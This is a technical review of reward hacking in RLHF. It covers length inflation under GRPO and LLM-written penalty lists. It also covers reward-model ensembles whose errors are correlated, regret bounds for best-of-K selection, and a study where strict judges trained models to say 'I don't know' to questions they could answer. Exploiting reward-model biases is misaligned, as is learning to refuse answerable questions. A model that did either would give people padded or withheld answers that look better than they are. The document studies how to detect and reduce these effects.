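Once every answer in a group begins with "Okay", a bias towards that opening no longer favours any of them over the others. A bias towards length can still have an effect when all answers have become long, because some are longer than others. If a reward model adds w points per word, an answer of length ℓ gains w(ℓ − ℓ̄) relative to a group with average length ℓ̄. The covariance between length and this gain is w times the variance of the lengths. If all answers double in length, this variance quadruples, so the pressure towards longer answers can grow during training.

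Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, measured how length grew under GRPO. They trained two Qwen3 models for 400 steps on chat prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt and scoring them with the reward model Skywork. Of their two benchmarks, only AlpacaEval corrects its scores for length. The table gives average lengths in tokens. "Rescaled" refers to their remedy.

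| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | Length | AlpacaEval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, rescaled | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, rescaled | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

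With ordinary GRPO, answers became at least twice as long on both benchmarks. The smaller model improved by 19 points on Arena-Hard but lost 6 on AlpacaEval, so at least part of its apparent improvement came from length. Li and colleagues had put the reward scores through the sigmoid that Fu and colleagues proposed, centred on a reference answer, but the answers still got longer.

Their remedy multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + αℓ/ℓ̄), where ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the group's average length. For chat they set α to 0.00133. If rewards are close to 1, an answer twice as long as average loses only about 0.0013 compared with an average one. Such a small penalty can matter only if the other differences in reward are also tiny, as one would expect once the sigmoid saturates. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then enlarges the penalty and the other differences alike.

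Length can also grow under GRPO when the rewards are correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO's original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. If an answer has a negative advantage, the penalty on each token therefore gets weaker as the answer gets longer. Li and colleagues' formula for GRPO leaves out this division, which supports their view that the reward model made chat answers longer.

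### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, uses a second language model to look for habits that the reward model appears to favour. Every five steps, this model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups. It sees their scores and whether each answer's advantage was positive or negative. If it finds an undesirable habit among the higher-scoring answers in at least two groups, it writes a short description, which becomes a penalty unless an existing one already covers the habit. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

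r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply to the answer)

Penalties leave the list when none of the answers checked in a step trigger them.

In the counselling run, GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties. Some were for wording, such as opening with conversational filler, and others were for content, such as explaining neurobiology to patients who hadn't asked. The share of replies that began with "Okay" at first grew just as it had without Dynalize, but it stopped growing once a penalty covered such openings.

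If a trait earns a reward of δ and a penalty of λ, the gradient becomes (δ − λ)p(1 − p). When λ is larger than δ, the trait becomes rarer, but the gradient shrinks toward zero as p does. This fits Baldo and colleagues' finding that the most common habits declined sharply but persisted at low rates until the end of training.

The formula also shows why the penalty has to be applied early, before every answer in a group has the trait. Once every answer has it, each receives the same penalty, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the penalty just as it cancels the bonus. GLM 5.2 would also have trouble finding the trait at that point, because it is instructed to look for flaws that the higher-scoring answers have and the lower-scoring ones lack.

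| Benchmark | Reward model only, peak | Reward model only, step 200 | Dynalize, peak | Dynalize, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize's final scores are higher than the best scores of the runs without it, so it helped more than stopping those runs at their peaks would have. Its benchmark scores still fell slightly from their own peaks. At the end of training, more than 90 per cent of counselling replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

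GLM 5.2 also scored the benchmarks, so the results could favour a policy trained to avoid the habits it marks down. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's lead late in training was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. The paper reports no such check for the stories. About half of the lead on MindEval comes from the criterion for natural, unformulaic language, a quality many of the penalties also target.

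Dynalize works because it adds information that the reward model doesn't have. The reward model's scores don't mark "Okay" as a flaw, so no method of subtracting or ranking those scores could have identified it as one. GLM 5.2 supplies its own standard for a good reply, and any bias in that standard enters the training too. Some of its penalties are matters of taste, such as one against stories with invented documents or system logs. A run trained on the penalties alone would show how much of the improvement depends on the reward model.

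Beam's developers also used outside information when their model began asking needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversations. It had learned to do this from tasks that required asking the user for missing details. The developers added two graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content, and multiplied the preference reward by the graders' results. They weighted each type of flaw based on how often the grader's verdicts had matched human labels. According to the report, this reduced the needless questions.

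### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues also tested two changes that might have made the penalties unnecessary. The first was to train on whole conversations. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average score of those replies. The reward model received the policy's earlier replies as part of the conversation, so it could have given repetitive replies lower scores, but it didn't do so enough to matter. Without penalties, the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, as before. With Dynalize, the MindEval score stayed high. Several of the penalties were the same as before, including those against asking several questions at once.

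For the second change, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found. They built about 15,000 new pairs from answers the policy had generated during training. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and scored high under the original reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples in the original training data.

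The MindEval score of a policy trained on the new reward model also rose at first and then fell. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data, 78.48 and 78.61 per cent, so this standard measure gave little indication of whether retraining had made the reward model harder to exploit.

Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new weaknesses after developers correct the old ones, and they describe the habits found with the new reward model as mostly different. But at least six of the 15 new penalties target familiar habits, including restating the patient's words before asking a question, offering a choice of answers, and asking several questions at once. Retraining therefore seems to have left some old biases in place. One reason may be that the original reward model helped choose the preferred answers, so any bias without a penalty could pass into the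 new data.

Retraining may also have created the opposite bias. One of the new penalties was for ending a conversation with a single word or fragment, such as "Night." Many of the original penalties were for habits that make replies longer, so the preferred answers in the new pairs were probably shorter on average, and the new reward model may have learned to favour brevity itself.

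## Ensembles and best-of-K selection: when several judges share an error

Comparing answers doesn't remove a reward model's response-dependent errors, because the same model scores every candidate. One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. If each model errs on different answers, averaging will dilute the mistakes.

### Reward models that differ in their random seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this remedy. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5, changing only the random seed, which determines each copy's initial parameters and the sample of text it learns from. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as an assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the source.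 They repeated this at three model sizes.

On held-out preferences, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones matched the human choice between two Reddit summaries 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more in best-of-K selection, in which a language model writes K answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. When choosing from 64 summaries, two reward models picked the same one 43 per cent of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26 per cent of the time if they had different pretraining.

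Selecting summaries with a reward model raised their average score from 0.67 to 2.88, as measured by that same model. The gain was 89 per cent as large when measured by other models with the same pretraining, and 76 per cent as large when measured by models with different pretraining. The shortfall reflects the selecting model's own errors, some of which are shared by models with the same pretraining.

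Ensembles whose members differ in pretraining should therefore work better, and they did. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the selected answer beat an unselected one, with a larger T5 reward model as the judge. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five of the largest models.

| Reward model | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
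| Five, same pretraining | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five, different pretraining | 90.0 | 81.6 |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. In its ratings, single models were again worse on both tasks, but the two kinds of ensemble differed significantly only on the summaries.

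In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. On Reddit summaries, with the smallest reward models, cutting the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score from the larger judge from −0.40 to −1.78 when a single model supplied the reward. With an ensemble of five models that had different pretraining, the score still fell, from −0.37 to −0.82.

Some habits spread just as they would have with one judge. About 8 per cent of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, but the share grew to roughly half after training with the ensemble, as it did with three of its members separately. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual mistakes less likely but the summary less useful. All the members rewarded these changes, so averaging their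 scores did not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Ensembles can also make prompt-level offsets matter again. Each Bradley–Terry model may add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. These constants don't affect how the ensemble's mean ranks candidates, because their average is the same for every candidate. But if one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', the *minimum* of the ensemble is always that model's score, and the other judges have no influence. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

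### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab work out how much averaging can achieve. Their decomposition of a score into quality, offset and response-dependent error gives each judge j its own error e_j. Suppose there are J judges, each error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors on the same answer is ρ. The sum of the errors then has J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error ē:

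Var(ē) = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the errors were uncorrelated, this would be σ²/J. One can therefore express the correlation as a loss of judges, by asking how many uncorrelated ones would give the same variance:

effective number of judges = J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding more judges helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

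In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven developers. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators was taken as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

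Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Ambiguous questions could account for some of this. When the annotators are split, the majority answer is partly arbitrary, and all the judges that choose the other answer are marked wrong together. But even on questions where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On pairs of answers from RewardBench, they were equivalent to 2.0. The majority vote on those pairs was right 92.7 per cent of the time and the best single judge 95.5 per cent, although a developer without the right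 answers wouldn't know which judge that was.

Judges with different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with classifier-like models that return only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. On graded criteria, the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Passing uncertain cases from one kind to the other gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

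### What best-of-K selection can lose

Suppose an ensemble picks the candidate with the highest mean score out of K. Afrin and Shihab define the regret as the quality of the best candidate minus the quality of the one picked. Let y* be the best candidate, ŷ the pick, and b̄ the judges' average offset for the prompt. Since ŷ has the highest mean score,

q(ŷ) + b̄ + ē(ŷ) ≥ q(y*) + b̄ + ē(y*)

The offset appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

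q(y*) − q(ŷ) ≤ ē(ŷ) − ē(y*)

The regret is therefore at most the gap between the largest and smallest mean error among the candidates. If the tails of these errors are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the largest of K errors is at most √(2v log K) on average, and the smallest is at least the negative of that. So

average regret ≤ 2√(2v log K)

For normal errors, v is the variance of the ensemble's mean error, including common-mode errors, which all judges make on the same answer. If each judge's error is e_j = c + u_j, where c is the common part and the u_j are independent of it and of one another, then with J judges v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. The subtraction above doesn't remove c either, because c differs between candidates, while b̄ is the same for all of them.

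The table applies these formulas to five judges with σ = 1 and K = 16. Disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, assuming they share the same offset. The last column gives the actual average regret if quality is also normal with standard deviation 1 and independent of the errors.

| ρ | Effective judges | Variance of mean error | Expected disagreement | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
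|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 4.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.7 | 0.52 |

Raising the correlation ρ between judges from 0 to 0.5 raises the bound from about 2.1 to 3.6. With uncorrelated judges, the same increase would require going from 16 candidates to 4,096, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates, K.

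The bound is a loose upper limit, so it is more useful for identifying which errors matter than for predicting how much regret they cause. In this example, picking one of the 16 candidates at random would lose only 1.77 on average, less than the smallest bound in the table. Afrin and Shihab simulated the same normal model for 120 combinations of J, K and ρ, with 50,000 prompts each, and the average regret never exceeded 11.6 per cent of the bound.

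The normal model also leaves out the worst kind of reward hacking, in which further search or training lowers quality. In this model, shared errors reduce the benefit of a larger K, but a larger K always improves the expected quality of the pick. With ρ = 0.5, for example, expected quality rises from 1.40 at K = 16 to 1.64 at K = 32. For quality to fall, as it did in the training runs of Eisenstein and Baldo and their colleagues, either large errors must be more common among the highest-scoring answers than this model allows, or the policy must learn to produce such errors.

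### Why the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error

Suppose five judges all give an answer written as a list 7 points and one written as a plain paragraph 5. They would give the same scores whether the list is two points better or the answers are equally good and every judge overrates lists by two points.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Take any function h of the answer that averages zero over the candidates for a prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

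r_j = q + b_j + e_j = (q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h)

Every score stays the same, and so does anything computed from the scores, including averages, correlations and rankings. Distinguishing a shared error from real quality therefore requires either information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about what such errors look like.

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal a shared error either, since the error moves all their scores together. In the table above, disagreement and the variance of the mean error always add up to σ² = 1. If the judges are equally unreliable, an ensemble whose judges agree more is less accurate, because they share more of their error.

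This limits the usual ways of making an ensemble cautious. Some developers use the lowest score instead of the mean, and others subtract a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers these rules:

r̃ = −β log( average over judges of e^(−r_j/β) )

A very large β gives the mean of the judges' scores, a β close to zero gives the minimum, and for normally distributed scores the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If eight of ten judges score an answer highly and two don't, a small β gives the two low scores more weight. But if all ten add a bonus h to an answer, the factor e^(−h/β) comes out of the average and r̃ rises by exactly h, whatever the value of β.

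### Measuring quality from outside

An outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, can be a human rating, a program that checks the answer, or a reward model that isn't in the ensemble. They show that noise in the anchor looks like an error that the judges share. If the anchor gives q + η, where η is its error, then judge j's measured error is e_j − η. Every judge's measured error contains the same η, which adds the variance of η to the estimated variance of the ensemble's mean error.

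They therefore use two anchors, with errors η₁ and η₂. They measure the judges' errors once against each anchor and take the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, this covariance depends only on the judges' errors. In a simulation with four judges and a true variance of 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

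It is hard to find an anchor whose errors are independent of the judges' errors. If the anchor shares the judges' preference for lists, that preference cancels in e_j − η, the difference between judge j's error and the anchor's, and the bias is mistaken for quality. Adding a second anchor with the same preference would not reveal the bias.

Afrin and Shihab compared two possible anchors, reward models based on Llama and Mistral, on answers from a small Qwen model. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, where the anchors tended to rank answers in opposite orders, the ensemble's estimated regret was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which anchor a developer trusts, and the two-anchor method has worked only in simulations, where the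 errors were independent by construction.

### Audits of real reward models

In a larger audit, Afrin and Shihab compared one reward model with an ensemble of four from three model families. For each of 200 test prompts, the judges chose among 32 answers from each of two small language models. Afrin and Shihab measured quality with a held-out Llama reward model. Overstatement is the ensemble's score for the chosen answer minus that answer's measured quality.

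| Model writing the answers | Judges | Effective judges | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 1 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four judges reduced the overstatement by 33 and 46 per cent, but the regret by only 10 and 16 per cent. A more accurate score for the chosen answer doesn't mean that the ensemble chose a much better one. The effective numbers may be too low, since noise in the single anchor counts as shared error. The comparison also can't separate the effect of having more judges from the effect of which models were added, because the three added models may be better or worse than the first.

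A second audit avoided both problems. It tested every subset of five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. SmolLM2-360M generated 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct on 44 of them. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score from the five judges solved 12 problems, which was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Ranking answers by their lowest score from any judge, penalising disagreement, and weighting judges by the covariance of their errors each solved 13. With so few correct answers to find, the audit couldn't have detected a modest advantage for any of these rules.

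Afrin and Shihab also derive a guarantee on regret that assumes only that scores fall within a fixed range, not that their tails are normal. With the 80 measured pairs of answers they had, the guarantee was too loose to rule out any possible level of regret. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Agreement across prompts and choice within one

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with human or reference labels over many prompts. Landesberg shows that this overstates the judge's ability to choose between answers to a single prompt. On 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four candidates each, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels. Subtracting each prompt's average from both lowered the correlation to 0.27. Picking the highest-scoring candidate captured 21 per cent of the possible gain over a random pick and found the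 best of the four 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

The cause is the part of the score that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Since 81 per cent of the variance in the reference labels was between prompts, a judge that gave every answer its prompt's average quality score would reach a correlation of √0.81 = 0.9 with those labels, but it could not choose between answers to the same prompt.

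Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6 |

The overall correlation ranked these judges correctly, so it can still help a developer choose among them, but it is a poor guide to how much selection will gain. Rescaling the scores to match the labels better raised the overall correlation by an average of 23 per cent but left the gain from selection about the same, because the rescaling used an increasing function, which doesn't change which answer ranks first.

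Side-by-side judging helped GPT-5 a lot when it chose between two answers, but not when it chose among four. In a pilot with 40 prompts, scoring each answer separately captured 79.8 per cent of the possible gain, while judging all six pairs captured 68.6 per cent. For GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, the figures were 26.2 and 12.3 per cent.

### Ensembles in training

If disagreement marks the answers on which judges can still improve, it might at least help in choosing training data. Afrin and Shihab tried this in a small pilot with DPO. They trained some models on the prompts where the judges disagreed most and others on random prompts, and labelled the pairs in both sets using the ensemble's mean score. In three pairs of runs, a held-out judge scored the models trained on high-disagreement prompts higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference runs from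 −0.023 to 0.069. With three pairs, the exact test they used can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, so no outcome could have been statistically significant.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides stronger evidence about shared errors in training. Yue and Vance used GRPO to train two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5. To stop the judges from accepting too many wrong answers, Yue and Vance raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers.

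At that threshold, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia. The training set contained only twelve such questions that Llama answered correctly, and Qwen3.5-9B rejected eleven of those answers. After training with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, Llama refused 98 per cent of the held-out questions about former capitals that it could answer before. It could still produce most of the answers when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", giving the right capital for 94 per cent of the questions it had refused.

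Subtracting the group mean can't prevent this, even though the judge's doubt is about a kind of question. Suppose six of eight candidates answer "Rome" and two decline. If the judge accepts "Rome", the six get an advantage of +0.125. If it rejects "Rome", they get −0.125 and the two refusals get +0.375. The doubt lowers the reward for every real answer but not for a refusal, so it is a response-dependent error.

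Taking a majority vote of several judges didn't help either. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases. A majority vote of five judges, equally strict overall, therefore rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two trained models refused 85 and 95 per cent of the former capitals they had known. Strictness alone doesn't explain this, because when Yue and Vance used the answer key and added enough random rejections to make the models decline equally often, the models refused 19 and 50 per cent of those capitals.

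A reward with no bias about former states did help. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 samples agreed, or "I don't know" if they didn't. Models trained this way refused 9 and 11 per cent of the questions about former capitals. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, they scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with the answer key. The method depends on the model's confidence being roughly right. On one dataset where Qwen was overconfident, it scored 3.4 points lower than when trained with the answer key, until the researchers raised the threshold from 20 to 27.
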